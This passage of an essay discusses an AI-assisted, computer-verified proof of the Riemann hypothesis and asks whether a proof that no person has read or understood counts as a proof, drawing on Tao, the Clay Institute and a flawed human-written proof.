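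Filling in the outline was harder. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, said within days of the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with help from three AI models, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists the work that followed by the end of the month, including a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it assumes without proof.

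On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians gathered in a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, described human understanding of the proof as still to come.

The company Axiom had by then extended the method to other number systems, though its result depends on three published theorems that the company has not yet proved in Lean. Extending an idea to new cases is normally good evidence that someone has understood it. But McBurnett says that AI was doing much of the searching and drafting in all these efforts, so the extension may show only that another machine can use the proof. It would be much better evidence that people had learned the method if a number theorist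 adapted it without AI.

### Is an unread proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share it. Their main reason is that someone who follows a proof can check the theorem themselves instead of taking anybody's word for it. They accept that mathematicians often rely on one another's results, and that published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. But a reader can in principle go back to the argument, whereas someone who accepts 17 million unread lines is relying on software.

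This "in principle" raises the same difficulty as it did for Deutsch. In principle a person could also read the 17 million lines, given 142 years. If that doesn't count because nobody lives that long, then what matters is length, and the compact edition may already be short enough. By the estimate Jay quotes, it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry whose proof fills well over 10,000 journal pages. But each of those pages had an author who understood it, and De Toffoli and Duede could reasonably reply that the Riemann proof will count as a proof once each of its pages also has someone who understands it.

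But a proof that people can understand may still be wrong. Also in November, Alessandro Masullo announced a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Wiles's first version had a serious gap too, which came to light two months into an intensive review. The experts who read that proof to check it also learned how it worked. Now that computers can check proofs, mathematicians don't have to read one to find out whether it is right, and they may never read it.

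People who only want to use a theorem have good reason to be satisfied with a verified one, even if they don't understand its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so a programmer can now rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis holds. The Lean and Mathlib communities are fully confident in the result but still look forward to others explaining its ideas. Anthropic says computer-checked proofs should not replace readable ones, but may be the only way to keep up with the number of results AI produces.

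The Clay Mathematics Institute, in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), treats correctness and understanding as separate requirements. It calls the announcement historic and does not question the proof, but says the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". This distinction seems the most useful way to describe the situation. De Toffoli and Duede could agree with the Lean community that the theorem is true and that people don't yet understand why. They would then disagree mostly about whether "proof" should mean showing that the theorem is true or understanding why it is.

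### The first proof and the right one

The mathematician Terence Tao had anticipated much of this in a lecture in the summer of 2026. McBurnett recounts that Tao argued mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining, checking and reorganising an existing proof. Tao thought the most valuable part of this work was finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

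A first proof tends to be long because people take whatever route they can find and have little reason to tidy it up before they know where it leads. Alpöge expected the Riemann proof to become much simpler, probably at once, and was right about the number of lines. Anyone who concluded from the original release that the argument was too complex for people to learn would have been judging a proof at least 150 times as long as it needed to be.

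But the shortest proof may not be the right one either. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Other mathematicians mostly ignored his argument. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824, but he compressed the proof to save on printing costs, and the result was so hard to follow that he published a longer version two years later. Sernau's readable edition is four times as long as the compact one for a similar reason.

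Claude measured its shortening of the Riemann hypothesis proof by the number of lines, which a computer can count without knowing what readers find difficult. Writing a good explanation requires that knowledge. Tao calls AI's record at writing explanations "decidedly mixed" so far, because models tend to explain trivial steps at length and say too little about the interesting ones.
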